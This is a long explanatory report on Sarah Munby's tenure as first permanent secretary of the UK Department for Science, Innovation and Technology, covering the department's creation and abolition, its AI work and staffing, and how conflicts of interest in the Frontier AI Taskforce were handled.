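# Sarah Munby and the creation of the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology

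## How the new department was put together

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was a UK government ministry that funded public research, made policy on digital technology and online safety, and housed the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak created it on 7 February 2023, and Andy Burnham dissolved it on 20 July 2026, the day he became prime minister. Sarah Munby, its first permanent secretary, ran it from its creation until July 2025.

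A permanent secretary is the most senior civil servant in a UK department, who runs it and serves whichever ministers are in office. Munby reached that rank unusually fast. According to the Centre for Science and Policy's short online profile, *Sarah Munby*, she started as an assistant economist in the environment ministry, then moved to the consultancy McKinsey, where she came to lead the strategy and corporate finance practice in the UK and Ireland. She was a partner there when she returned to government in July 2019 as a director general, one rank below permanent secretary, at the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS). Jim Dunton (2025), in *DSIT perm sec to quit civil service*, dates her promotion to permanent secretary of BEIS to July 2020, a few months into the pandemic. BEIS was then providing emergency loans and grants to businesses, and it later had to help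 households through the energy crisis.

### What the job let her decide

Ministers decide policy. In an interview with Suzannah Brecknell (2023) for the magazine *Civil Service World*, Munby said "it is completely correct" that decisions in government go up to secretaries of state. A permanent secretary is responsible for the organisation, and decides which teams exist, who leads them, what systems they use and where they sit.

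She also has some power over ministers' spending plans. The permanent secretary is usually the department's accounting officer, who answers personally to Parliament for how the department spends public money. An accounting officer who thinks a minister's plan is improper or poor value can refuse to go ahead unless the minister gives a written instruction and so takes responsibility for the decision.

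In March 2024, Munby and her secretary of state, Michelle Donelan, appeared together before the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee. Donelan had written to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that funds research, to question how it had appointed a member of an equality panel, and she had publicised the letter on X. She later withdrew her concerns, and £15,000 went to settle the legal case. In the transcript, *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024), Donelan told peers that the department's accounting officer had approved the legal spending. She presented the letter as her own decision and apologised for having made it public.

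### The split of February 2023

Whitehall calls the creation, merger or abolition of departments a machinery-of-government change, and the prime minister decides whether to make one. Nobody has described Munby playing a part in this one. She told Brecknell (2024), in a joint interview a year later, that she was getting her three children through breakfast when the call came. Gareth Davies, who had been running the trade department for only a few weeks, was in New York. When he got a message to ring the cabinet secretary, the head of the civil service, he searched Twitter for a clue to what was happening and found nothing.

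Sunak had split BEIS into three. Davies took charge of a new Department for Business and Trade, Jeremy Pocklington of a Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, and Munby of DSIT. DSIT received science, research and innovation from BEIS, and digital and technology work from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government, lost part of its role in science. Brecknell mentioned in the 2023 interview that the Government Office for Science no longer sat there, and Civil Service World reported at the time of the split that the government's chief scientific adviser would work from the new department. By Brecknell's count, DSIT's units came from four ministries. The Institute for Government pointed out that DSIT started with the smallest ministerial team of the new departments.

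Munby wrote to all staff on the day. Her message began "Well that was a call I didn't expect" and described getting "the mini-Munbies" off to school before "the boss" wanted to speak. She told Brecknell that she had immediately thought about who should hear what, when and how, because people needed to know quickly that their jobs were safe. She was sad to lose BEIS and assumed that her staff would have mixed feelings too.

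She also said that the change had "a pretty compelling logic", and Davies used nearly the same phrase a year later. Serving permanent secretaries do not criticise a prime minister's decisions in a trade magazine, so their praise is weak evidence that the decision was good. Better evidence comes from Heloise Dunlop's comment piece for the Institute for Government, *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*. The think tank is usually sceptical of such changes, but Dunlop, writing after the department's abolition, judged that its creation was one of the rare reorganisations that had been thought through. It put related policy areas together, and businesses and scientists welcomed it.

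### Influence, people and innovation

By June 2023 Munby was working from a temporary office in the Treasury's building. She told Brecknell that she wanted DSIT to have a strong voice in Whitehall and beyond, to attract and keep the best people, whom she called the department's "one strategic asset", and to be the most innovative department in government. By that she meant more experiments, a greater appetite for risk, simpler processes and better use of technology in its own work.

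Outsiders doubted that the department would gain the influence it aimed for. One observer had asked Brecknell whether science would still have enough "purchase" at the centre of government with the Government Office for Science gone from the Cabinet Office. Munby disagreed with the premise, replying, "A secretary of state is good purchase." She argued that nearly all of the big problems facing government now cut across departments, so more coordination by the Cabinet Office could not be the answer, and departments would have to get better at working with each other.

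Her reply is partly persuasive. A seat in Cabinet does matter, and science had no department of its own when it was part of BEIS. But the secretary of state still has to win arguments against colleagues with larger budgets, and Dunlop, who thought well of DSIT, conceded that it had struggled at the start to influence the rest of government.

Ministers gave DSIT the Science and Technology Framework of March 2023, a cross-government plan in ten strands, for this purpose. Donelan told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which scrutinised the department, that DSIT's role was to hold other departments to account for delivering the plan. In the transcript of that hearing, *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2023), the MP James Davies asked who kept the work coherent, given a framework, six priorities and some 15 strategies or visions.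 "It would be me and the Permanent Secretary," Donelan answered. She added that a group of departments now met to coordinate.

Another member, Graham Stringer, asked how anyone would know whether Britain had become a "scientific superpower", the government's stated goal for 2030. Munby said that no single measure would be enough. The department tracked public and private research spending, citations and patents, venture capital, and the output of particular industries. That is a reasonable way to follow a national economy, but using so many measures makes it hard to attribute any change to one department. In the 2023 interview, Munby attached no figures to her own aims for DSIT.

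Munby saw rank as the obstacle to innovation. She told Brecknell that people agree with you more as you become more senior, and that this is "not because you get wiser". She thought this was a real danger in an organisation that depended on ideas from below. Since ministers would still take the decisions, she focused on how senior officials behaved, saying they should create opportunities for challenge and thank the people who offered it. She also disliked the assumption that the civil service was failing at innovation, and cited the vaccine programme, furlough and the new research agency Aria, which accepts a higher risk of failure in what it funds.

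Munby, who had run both departments, also said that DSIT had "less immediate short-term crisis handling" than BEIS, which gave its leaders more room to think about the long term. In her view, several years of emergencies had trained officials to work quickly but weakened their habit of thinking long term. But Donelan was due to start maternity leave ten weeks after DSIT's creation, which Munby later told Brecknell put "rocket boosters" under the work. She doubted that any other department had laid the groundwork for as much in ten weeks. Asked at the end of 2023 to sum up her year in three words, she chose "exciting, inspiring and hectic" (Civil Service World, *Culture matters a lot*, 2023).

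### Joining up the parts

Munby had to turn units from four ministries into one organisation. DSIT had three groups, each under a director general, and a central team for strategy and coordination. The three successor departments chose to share some corporate services, such as pay, recruitment, accounts and IT. According to Brecknell, a new integrated centre provided human resources and finance for DSIT and the energy department, and some specialised services, such as counter-fraud work, for all three. A cross-government board oversaw the transition.

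The corporate staff had the hardest time. As Pocklington acknowledged, they were moving everyone else's budgets and systems without knowing which department they would end up in themselves. Munby called them "pretty heroic" and said that in the early days people had tried "to stretch themselves across multiple departments", which had not always been easy.

In the summer of 2023 Munby sounded confident about setting up the department. Machinery-of-government changes have their challenges, she told Brecknell, "but we know how to do them". By the first anniversary she was more guarded. "We're not done," she said in the joint interview of February 2024, and she put finishing "a single department" at the top of her list for the coming year. She thought DSIT had probably had the most complex job of the three, and its staff had not yet been able to come together in one building.

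It is hard to judge whether a year was too long. DSIT was the only new department that had to combine large parts of both BEIS and DCMS, and it published a national framework and a plan for regulating AI in its first months, during the merger. Munby argued that this had helped, because "there's nothing like real work" for turning strangers into colleagues. Davies saw a danger that the opposite course would leave everyone in a merged organisation looking inwards. He gave the merger to a dedicated team and let everyone else get on with their jobs.

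Dunlop, drawing on a 2019 report by her colleagues Durrant and Tetlow, writes that reorganising departments can cost hundreds of millions of pounds. This includes new computer systems, aligning the salaries of staff from different ministries who do the same job for different pay, and the work lost while staff are occupied with the reorganisation. The figure is the high end for departmental restructuring in general, not an estimate of what DSIT cost to set up.

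At the Commons hearing of 13 December 2023, the MP Rebecca Long Bailey said that the main estimates for 2023–24, the spending plans that departments put to Parliament, showed DSIT's administration costs down by 12.5%, with reductions of 20% in core areas such as staff costs. She asked how this would affect a new department. Munby replied that she would need to see which numbers Long Bailey was comparing, but that they were "probably technical adjustments", and that a 20% reduction in administrative positions was "certainly not, in any sense, happening on the ground". Her denial was about posts, although Long Bailey had asked about costs. The figures could quite plausibly have been an accounting effect, since budgets were moving between ministries that year, but Munby did not show that they were. She was more definite about UKRI, for which the last spending review had set "quite ambitious"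 targets on running costs and headcount.

At the same hearing, Long Bailey, the MP for Salford, was pleased that DSIT had announced the day before that its second headquarters would be in her city. She was less pleased that the department's publicity had placed it in Manchester. Munby had set up a second headquarters for BEIS in Manchester and Salford, according to the University of Manchester's *Sarah Munby*, and later did the same for DSIT. She told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that staff were beginning to approach local schools and universities, and that the department could recruit from the area's technology firms. The second headquarters fitted a wider programme, Places for Growth, for moving civil service jobs out of London. Munby believed the change would last this time because ministers had become willing to hold meetings by video. She saw a risk that whoever sat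 closest would have more influence, so she wanted every discussion of how the department ran to start by asking what it meant outside London.

### Expansion in 2024, abolition in 2026

The department grew again after Labour won the July 2024 election. Within weeks, the new prime minister, Keir Starmer, moved the government's own digital teams from the Cabinet Office to DSIT. Modern Civil Service (2024), a government blog, lists three of them: the Incubator for AI (which builds AI tools for public services), the Central Digital and Data Office and the Government Digital Service. Starmer made his statement on the transfers on 24 July, according to a parliamentary answer in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024).

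Until then, DSIT had mostly made policy and handed out research money. After the change, Munby's department also had engineers and designers working on services for the rest of the state. Dunlop reports early problems, with difficulty recruiting to senior roles and a good deal of further reorganisation.

Munby announced in March 2025 that she would leave the civil service that summer, calling her five years as a department head "an extraordinary tour of duty", as Dunton reported. Her successor, Emran Mian, had been DSIT's director general for digital technologies and telecoms, according to Times Higher Education's *Emran Mian named as next DSIT permanent secretary* (2025), which also reports that the department allocated £13.9 billion in research funding.

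Mian had the job for a year before Burnham abolished the department. The government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*, of 22 July 2026, gave the official explanation that technology and innovation "are not separate sectors of our economy" and belong wherever they can have the most direct effect. Science and innovation went to an enlarged Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). Telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service went to DCMS. Dunlop noted that most of these changes returned responsibilities to where they had been before 2023.

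Dunlop called the break-up a mistake, partly because DSIT had only just come through the upheaval of its creation and its staff would now have to start again. Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons committee, feared fragmentation and overloaded departments, but *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (Markson, 2026) quotes her telling reporters that the idea of spreading science and technology across government "has merit". There was a case for the change on Munby's own test of influence. Times Higher Education's *Editor’s note* relayed the argument that a bigger business department would have more influence in Cabinet than DSIT had, while accepting that creating and scrapping a ministry in little more than three years had wasted time and effort.

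Dismantling the department was also slow. More than seven weeks after the abolition, ministers wrote to the committee that it was still not settled where a few policy areas and corporate functions would go, according to MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026). They hoped to finish by the end of September. Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026) reported that the committee would become the Science and Technology Committee again, with an official remit covering only the Government Office for Science.

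Most responsibility for artificial intelligence moved to the centre of government. The fact sheet assigns AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office. A new AI Taskforce sits in a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. It is separate from the Frontier AI Taskforce that DSIT had set up in 2023. MLex reported that BIST kept the parts of AI policy that concern growth, innovation and infrastructure. The Incubator for AI, by then part of the Government Digital Service, was moving to DCMS.

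For AI, Burnham chose the arrangement that Munby had argued against in 2023, with the centre of government in charge of a problem that runs through every department. Dunlop doubted that it would work any better, because the Government Digital Service had struggled to change the rest of government when it sat in the Cabinet Office. By September the Cabinet Office was announcing the institute's senior appointments, such as the one in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). On 30 November 2026 the institute's directors published a letter to Burnham on its website, on a page whose footer still placed the institute within DSIT.

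## AI among the department's priorities and staff

AI was mentioned only once in the six priorities that the government gave DSIT in February 2023. The National Audit Office's *Departmental Overview 2022-23* (2023), written for the Commons committee, includes the full text. DSIT was to get more out of public research spending and encourage companies to do more research of their own. It was to help discoveries become businesses, which included building faster broadband, and to put public services such as the NHS and schools "at the forefront of innovation". The other three priorities were to work with scientists abroad, to reform laws and regulation, and to get the Online Safety Bill through Parliament. The mention of AI is at the end of the priority on legal reform, where "our pro-innovation approach to regulating AI" follows two bills on data protection and digital markets. The list does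 not mention the safety of advanced AI models.

The Science and Technology Framework, published a month later, gave AI more prominence, listing it as one of five critical technologies alongside engineering biology (designing biological systems on engineering principles), future telecoms, semiconductors and quantum technologies. Other technologies got larger headline sums. Ministers promised £2.5 billion for quantum and £2 billion for engineering biology, each over ten years. The nearest equivalent for AI in the 2023 budget was about £900 million for an exascale supercomputer, one of the most powerful class of machines, and a new pool of computing power for AI researchers. These totals cover different periods and kinds of spending, so the comparison is rough at best.

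By September 2024 AI had moved to the top of Munby's list of the department's achievements. Her statement at the front of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Annual report and accounts 2023–24* (2024) lists the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 first and credits it with establishing the AI Safety Institute. She also mentions the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments set out a shared view of AI's risks and opportunities. Broadband and the return to Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, come later. The order may reflect the summit's fame more than any ranking of hers. The report also lists the summit under three strands of the Framework, under the priority on international collaboration, and as a contribution to the United Nations goal on decent work. One summit can serve several aims, but a tally of the department's AI achievements should include it only once.

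### The priority that disappeared

The annual report lists five "early priorities", where there had been six. The one on public services has gone.

The omission does not look accidental. The report matches every strand of the Framework to an early priority except "innovative public sector". Donelan, the secretary of state, had already left the subject out in December 2023, when Rebecca Long Bailey asked about progress on the "six priorities" at the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. In the transcript, Donelan goes through five and does not mention public services.

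Yet the aim was official from the start, as it appears in the UK government's policy paper on the 2023 reorganisation, *Making government deliver for the British people*. According to Hansard, when Donelan presented the Framework to the Commons, she described a future NHS that used AI to find and treat cancer and heart disease.

Neither the annual report nor the National Audit Office's *An Overview of the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology* (2024), which repeats the list of five, gives a reason for the change. The most likely explanation, though still a guess, is that other parts of government were doing the work. The annual report identifies the Incubator for AI as a project of the Cabinet Office and No. 10, and Donelan told MPs that a Cabinet Office unit was looking at how public services could use AI, with DSIT in support. After Labour moved the government's digital teams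 into DSIT, the subject returned to the department's priorities, and a later DSIT web page lists "a modern digital government" as one of three. The work was certainly not finished when the National Audit Office surveyed government bodies in autumn 2023. Of the 87 that replied, 37% had put at least one use of AI fully into operation.

### Counting the people who worked on AI

At the hearing of 13 December 2023, Graham Stringer asked how many people in the department were working on AI. Donelan said the number was "expanding by the minute" and turned to Munby. Munby said around 120 people worked in dedicated AI teams, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's transcript, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). She added that other teams, such as online safety, also spent significant time on AI, but she could not put a number on that. When Stringer asked for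 a percentage, she said the department had "a little over 2,000 people" and put the share somewhere between 5% and 10%, depending on the definition.

The share comes to 6%, and the staff figures in the annual report hardly change it. It would be 5.8% based on the 2,069 people on DSIT's payroll at the end of March 2024, and 6.6% based on the year's average of 1,831 full-time equivalents. The top of Munby's range, 10%, is harder to reach because it would take about 200 people. The other 80 or so would have to come from adding up the hours of everyone who worked on AI for part of the week, which is possible, but nobody at the hearing tried to do it.

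It is also unclear whether the 120 included the Frontier AI Taskforce, the expert team that DSIT had set up that year and had just turned into the AI Safety Institute. Donelan said later in the session that the institute was part of the department, so Munby may well have counted it. If she did, fewer than 120 people worked on everything else, including AI regulation and the government's plans for computing power. The staff tables in the annual report do not resolve this or show how the AI teams grew afterwards, because they group people by grade, type of contract and personal characteristics, not by subject.

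The National Audit Office's two guides give a rougher indication. The first, from late 2023, does not mention AI by name in its list of the directors general's responsibilities. The second, which describes the department in September 2024, lists AI policy, the AI Safety Institute and the Incubator for AI separately under the director general for digital technology.

Greg Clark, who then chaired the committee, was more interested in whether the number was enough. He said the largest AI companies inevitably had many times more people working to influence the department than it had to respond to them. Donelan answered that DSIT had also recruited from civil society and smaller companies, and that ministers and officials divided their time carefully. This would help to stop the biggest companies from being the only ones heard, but it would not give the department more people to check what those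 companies told it.

### AI, chips and telecoms under one roof

Donelan thought any percentage would be incomplete. She told Stringer that AI was a foundational technology with links to engineering biology and semiconductors, and that the department did not have "such defined silos".

The main argument for a single technology department was that policy on one technology affects others. AI systems run on specialised chips, so semiconductor policy affects what AI researchers and companies can do. The National Audit Office makes a similar point about telecoms, where the next generation of networks could help both AI and quantum technologies. Donelan had previously been secretary of state at DCMS, which handled most semiconductor policy but not all of it ("half and half, basically"), and some AI policy. She said this split made it harder to be strategic.

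Munby told the committee that, under the new arrangement, the central strategy and coordination team looked after the whole Framework. The team supported work with other departments and made links within DSIT, for example between AI and quantum or between AI and semiconductors. She saw "that web of connections" as one of the department's strengths because it let officials look at a whole system when they might otherwise have fixed one issue at a time.

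The argument has merit, because two teams with the same permanent secretary can settle a disagreement without taking it to two sets of ministers. But neither Munby nor Donelan gave an example of a decision on AI that had turned out better because the chips team was in the same department. Munby made a similar claim a year later, after the digital teams had joined. She told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in December 2024 that staff had begun to find connections in policy and delivery across topics such as data and AI. When George Freeman, a former science minister, asked whether DSIT was still the lead department for turning research into industrial growth, she said that its role had not changed and that it now had "some added tools in our box". Her example was AI in healthcare, which could count as digital work or as science.

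Clark liked much about the new department but had doubts about the boundaries that remained. He saw a risk that health, business and energy would each look after their own part of science and that nobody would look after the whole. His example was the Rosalind Franklin Laboratory, a Covid testing centre near Leamington Spa on which the government had spent over £1 billion, and which had appeared for sale on the property website Rightmove. Munby had not been briefed on it, but by the end of the session she had confirmed that her staff were working on the question with the health department. She said that it was ultimately for health ministers to answer. Clark called the case a test of DSIT's leadership across Whitehall.

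The laboratory had nothing to do with AI, but his worry applied to AI as well. MPs at the same hearing asked what would protect the next election from deepfakes, the realistic fake audio and video that AI can produce. Donelan said that DSIT had "a seat at the table", but the security minister led the taskforce on defending democracy, and Donelan could not speak for its timetable. The Treasury led the programme on public sector productivity, where AI was to play a large part. Donelan named skills as one of four things AI depends on, along with computing power, algorithms and data, but skills were mainly the education department's responsibility. Bringing AI and semiconductors together had closed one gap, but AI has uses in almost every area of policy, and no department could have covered them all. The 2026 break-up put AI strategy and telecoms in different departments again.

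### Training everyone else

Stephen Metcalfe, another member of the committee, worked out the percentage from Munby's figures and asked about the other 94%. He suggested that everyone in the department responsible for AI ought to know something about it.

Munby agreed, and said the same applied to other technologies and to the wider civil service. She cited One Big Thing, a scheme to give every civil servant seven hours of data-related training that year. DSIT also offered training at various levels, including apprenticeships, some at postgraduate level. But she did not think training alone was enough. She said the department needed a balance between training in which "everybody is sheep-dipped", meaning that all staff get the same basic course, and bringing in people from outside who know the most advanced work.

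That seems sensible, since no short course will turn a policy official into a machine learning researcher. But it is a modest answer to Metcalfe's question. Seven hours is about one working day, and the subject was data, which only overlaps with AI. Munby gave no figure for how many of her staff had done any training on AI itself.

In the civil service's annual staff survey, which closed two months before the hearing, DSIT scored 50% for learning and development. The annual report lists this among the department's lowest results, along with pay and the management of change. The score is not specific to AI, and a department in the middle of a merger might expect poor results. But the report's 11 principal risks also include staff lacking the right skills and experience for a "demanding, complex, and fast-moving agenda", and new technologies bringing opportunities and risks faster than DSIT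 could respond.

Donelan was more confident in public. In March 2024 Lord Lucas asked her at the Lords Science and Technology Committee whether the department had enough staff with serious scientific training. "Yes," she said, and pointed to the people it had brought in from industry and research. Her answer does not quite contradict the register, because a principal risk is something that might happen, but the people who compiled the register plainly considered the question open.

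### Judging performance without published targets

Each department has an outcome delivery plan, which sets out what it intends to achieve and how it will measure progress. James Davies asked when DSIT would publish its plan, and Donelan replied that it would do so within a year of the department's creation. Munby apologised for making "a slight technical correction" and said Donelan was thinking of the update on the Framework. The delivery plans were staying internal that year across government, as ministers had told select committees by letter, but Munby expected the update to make most of DSIT's plan public.

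The update, published on 9 February 2024, described what the department had done under each strand and what it would do over the next 12 months. The annual report follows the same pattern and explains that DSIT had no priority outcomes or metrics from the most recent spending review. This was presumably because the review took place in 2021, before the department was created in 2023.

The result is a long list of things that DSIT announced, launched or published. For broadband, readers can at least check a figure, as the share of premises with access to a gigabit connection rose from 6% to over 80% in five years. The main entries for AI are a summit, a declaration, an institute and a response to a consultation. These are real pieces of work, but none of them shows whether AI in Britain became safer or more useful as a result. Munby had told Stringer that DSIT tracked a range of indicators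 privately, so it may have had better evidence than it published.

Some of the difficulty would have remained even if every plan had been published. When Metcalfe asked about the economic return on research funding, Donelan conceded that the evidence on which kinds of research bring the highest returns was less sophisticated than anyone would want. She said it was very hard to compare the return on a pound spent on engineering biology with the return on a pound spent on quantum. Munby added that the technologies "all interlink". She doubted that a complete answer was possible, but thought the committee would be right to expect her analysts to work on the question seriously over the coming years.

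Munby returned to measurement in March 2024, when Baroness Northover asked the ministerial team for metrics on growing companies. She said the priority technologies were "extremely fast-moving" and the department needed quicker ways to build and review its measures. She gave the example of a study of the engineering biology sector, in which analysts used AI and web scraping (automatically collecting material from websites) to find out what was happening, then linked the results to tax data. Munby did not want these methods to replace the large official datasets, which are slower but more robust.

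The method should give ministers an earlier view of a new industry. But an industry can grow for reasons unrelated to DSIT, so measuring its growth does not isolate the department's effect. The ordinary data was also incomplete. In December 2024 Freeman asked how much private research money each sector was attracting alongside the public money. Munby said that DSIT was working on this with the Office for National Statistics, but "we do not have those numbers yet".

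By then Labour's Peter Kyle was her secretary of state. He told the committee that he had set up a delivery unit and was getting a dashboard on which he could follow each of his priorities almost daily. MPs would not see all of it, because he wanted to find and help projects that were falling behind without doing so entirely in public, but he promised to look for a way to give the committee regular updates. This approach has some merit, since officials may be franker about a failing project if the figures will not appear in the newspapers. Lauren Sullivan, a committee member, said that dashboards she had seen at Kent County Council had shown everything as "absolutely rosy", "but it is not and it was not".

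## Outside experts and conflicts of interest in the AI Taskforce

The Frontier AI Taskforce was DSIT's best-known attempt to recruit the outside specialists that Munby had told MPs it needed. The government announced £100 million in start-up funding for it in April 2023, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to the Lords by the AI minister, Viscount Camrose (2023). It was first called the Foundation Model Taskforce, after the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, and ministers wanted it to help the country adopt safe AI. They renamed it on 7 September. According to DSIT's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a statement to Parliament, the new name reflected its role in evaluating risks from the most advanced systems.

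Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and entrepreneur who had co-written the annual State of AI report since 2018, became the Taskforce's unpaid chair and public face in June 2023. Yarin Gal, an Oxford researcher, was its first research director. The researchers worked alongside a team of civil servants, and the official who oversaw that team reported to Munby. As accounting officer, Munby answered to Parliament for the Taskforce's money.

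Three of the seven members of the Taskforce's advisory board worked on national security for the government, including Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Paul Christiano, of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, were AI researchers. Helen Stokes-Lampard came from medicine. The vice-chair, Matt Clifford, was a start-up investor who was then preparing the AI Safety Summit as Sunak's representative.

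On 26 October 2023 Sunak announced a permanent successor to the taskforce, the AI Safety Institute. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to Baroness Stowell, chair of the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, Donelan (2023) wrote that the institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. She argued that companies' own safety research followed no common standard, and that only governments could run tests that touched on national security. The institute would not be a regulator. Hogarth stayed on as chair.

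By February 2024, the planned funding to the end of the decade had reached £400 million, according to UK Parliament's *AI large language models have started a global discussion* (2024). In April, Donelan (2024) told the Lords committee that the institute had hired 30 technical experts and said the team had 168 years of experience in frontier AI, an average of between five and six years each. Her Labour successor, Peter Kyle, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Kyle (2025) said it would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and leave bias and freedom of speech to other parts of his department.

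### Few experts, most with something at stake

Donelan told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in December 2023 that some people reckoned everyone who truly understood the most advanced AI could fit into one train carriage. She said anyone with enough knowledge of the industry was "naturally going to have some conflicts of interest", because otherwise "they would have nothing to do with AI".

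This is mostly right about investors and company staff, though less obviously so about academics and officials, both of whom sat on the Taskforce's board. But ministers wanted someone who could build a technical team within months, and an investor who had spent years backing AI companies presumably had a good idea of whom to hire.

The Taskforce was going to form partnerships with AI companies, buy services and test models, so a chair who owned shares in one of those companies would have a conflict of interest. He could gain from a favourable verdict on its product or a harsh one on a rival's, and he would learn things that other investors did not know. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), which reported an investigation by The Citizens, warned that private interests might unduly influence the Taskforce. The investigators inferred this from the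 members' backgrounds, which can show a motive but not that anyone acted on it.

### How Munby reviewed the portfolio

When DSIT announced Hogarth's appointment, it said he had agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. It set no public deadline. On 22 September 2023, ten days after Hogarth appeared before her committee, Stowell wrote to Munby to ask what the department had done about his interests.

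Munby (2023) replied on 19 October that she had carried out "a full review" and that she and Hogarth had signed a joint statement of the measures they had agreed. She would not publish the statement because it was commercially sensitive, but she offered to meet the committee. The Taskforce followed DSIT's usual conflict-of-interest procedures, which covered interests that might only appear to be conflicts. Its members would also be subject to the usual rules on jobs after leaving government. She and Hogarth had reviewed his direct and indirect holdings and were settling a measure for each, based on the business's activities and the type of stake he held.

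She gave MPs a fuller account on 13 December. The department had first defined the scope of the Taskforce's work. Munby then "personally sat with Ian and went through every single line of his portfolio". He agreed to sell every holding within that scope at its value on the day of his appointment.

Fixing the price in advance was the cleverest part of the arrangement, because nothing the Taskforce did could then make those shares worth more to Hogarth. If he had promised to sell at the market price, he would have had a reason to delay while the market was rising. Munby said this came "at a significant personal cost to Ian", which is plausible given how much money was then flowing into AI companies. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, a register published later, confirms that the sales used June 2023 prices. It does not identify the buyers or show who kept any increase in the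 shares' value before the sale.

Starting from the scope of the work was also sensible, since an investor may hold stakes in dozens of companies, most of which have nothing to do with the job. But the outcome then depended on how the department defined that scope, which was changing. In its first six months the Taskforce changed its name, put more weight on risk and became a permanent institute. Munby's October letter allowed for this, at least on paper, by promising regular checks as the work developed.

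Munby extended the same approach to the other recruits. She told MPs that the checks varied because people had different levels of exposure to policy. DSIT built a dedicated conflicts team for the Taskforce so that it could have these conversations in a "robust, systematic and, if I may say, pacy way". Some delegation was unavoidable, since a permanent secretary can review one chairman's shares in person but not every researcher's. Munby did not tell the committee how many cases the team had handled or whether it had ever turned anyone away.

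### Taking the department's word

Rebecca Long Bailey asked whether DSIT would publish a declaration of outside interests for the institute's leaders. Munby said DSIT would not usually go beyond the normal arrangements for civil servants and public appointments. Long Bailey concluded that there would be no documentary evidence of the sales Munby had just described, and Munby said DSIT might provide further details once the sales were complete.

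"We just have to take your word for it," Long Bailey said.

"That is ultimately how the conflicts of interest process in Government usually works," Munby replied.

This is a fair description of the civil service. Departments deal with most officials' shares in private, and few people would want it otherwise. But the usual practice is a weak argument in Hogarth's case, because he was a prominent investor whom ministers had put in charge of examining an industry he had invested in.

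Munby's more specific reasons were better, up to a point. Commercial sensitivity matters while an owner is still trying to sell, because shares in private companies have few buyers, and a buyer who knows the seller has promised to sell can wait for a lower price. She also told MPs that running updates on large stakes in private companies could be "market moving". News that the government's AI chair was selling his stake in a start-up might well unsettle its other investors, even if he was selling only because of his new job.

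Both reasons largely cease to apply once the sales are done. Neither explains why DSIT could not set a public deadline, or describe in general terms what it was doing about the holdings Hogarth was keeping. Some of his investments were also already public. The Lords committee pointed to Hogarth's own website and to Crunchbase, a database of start-ups, as sources.

Stowell had written to Munby again on 30 November, two weeks before the hearing (Communications and Digital Committee, *Letter from the Chair to Sarah Munby*, 2023). The inquiry's list of publications includes no reply from Munby (UK Parliament, *Large language models*), but the committee discussed the matter with her in private.

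The committee published its conclusions on 2 February 2024 in the House of Lords report *Large language models and generative AI*. Peers praised Hogarth's commitment to public service and said the government's seriousness had reassured them. They saw no suggestion of a link between his investments, his appointment and later changes in AI policy. But they wanted more openness, because there had been no deadline for publicly confirming the conflict-of-interest measures and too little information about the kinds of measures involved. For senior AI roles, the committee recommended that the government publish an outline of these measures and confirm within six months of an appointment that they were complete. It argued that more transparency at the start would also help appointees by letting them answer questions about their finances directly.

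Six months is a reasonable, perhaps slightly tight, limit for selling shares in private companies. If it had applied to Hogarth, the confirmation would have been due in the same week as Munby's exchange with Long Bailey.

The government's response, which Donelan sent in April, agreed that it was important to guard against conflicts. It said that everyone joining the institute's research unit had to declare their interests, and that the department dealt with them under "the conflicts process agreed by the DSIT Permanent Secretary". The request had been for more openness about this process, which was Munby's, but the passage did not take up the six-month statement.

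### Sixteen months to confirmation

DSIT eventually confirmed most of the sales. It first published *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2024) on 18 October 2024, sixteen months after he became chair, and updated it the following February, after his reappointment.

The updated register lists four of Hogarth's investments that fell directly within the Taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He had sold his shares in the first three. He had also sold his stake in Faculty, another AI company, although the department considered it out of scope. DSIT does not list a sale of his Stability AI shares, but records that he had arranged to receive no personal financial gain from them. If those arrangements were sound, they should remove the financial motive as well as a sale would, but the register does not describe them.

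Stability AI is also a good example of how earlier disclosure would have helped. The Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023) shows that when Hogarth gave evidence to peers in September 2023, the company's head of public policy, Ben Brooks, was on the same panel of witnesses. Peers questioning the two men could clearly have used a list of the holdings that DSIT considered to be in conflict with Hogarth's job, although there was nothing improper in the two appearing together.

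It is not clear why the register appeared when it did. The sales may have been complete by then, or DSIT may have been responding to outside pressure, since eight days earlier it had answered a freedom of information request about two other appointees with shares in Faculty, Matt Clifford and Saul Klein. In *Declarations of interest for Matt Clifford and Saul Klein* (2024), DSIT said it was publishing Clifford's declaration that day because of "the wider public interest" in it. Klein's was already in the annual report. DSIT withheld the value of individual shareholdings as personal data.

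That seems a better balance than the one Munby defended in December 2023, because readers can see which companies were involved without learning how rich anyone is. However, the register also mentions, but does not name, further investments that DSIT judged unrelated to the institute's work. Nobody outside the department can check whether that judgment was right, which was a large part of Long Bailey's complaint.

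### Interests that nobody can sell

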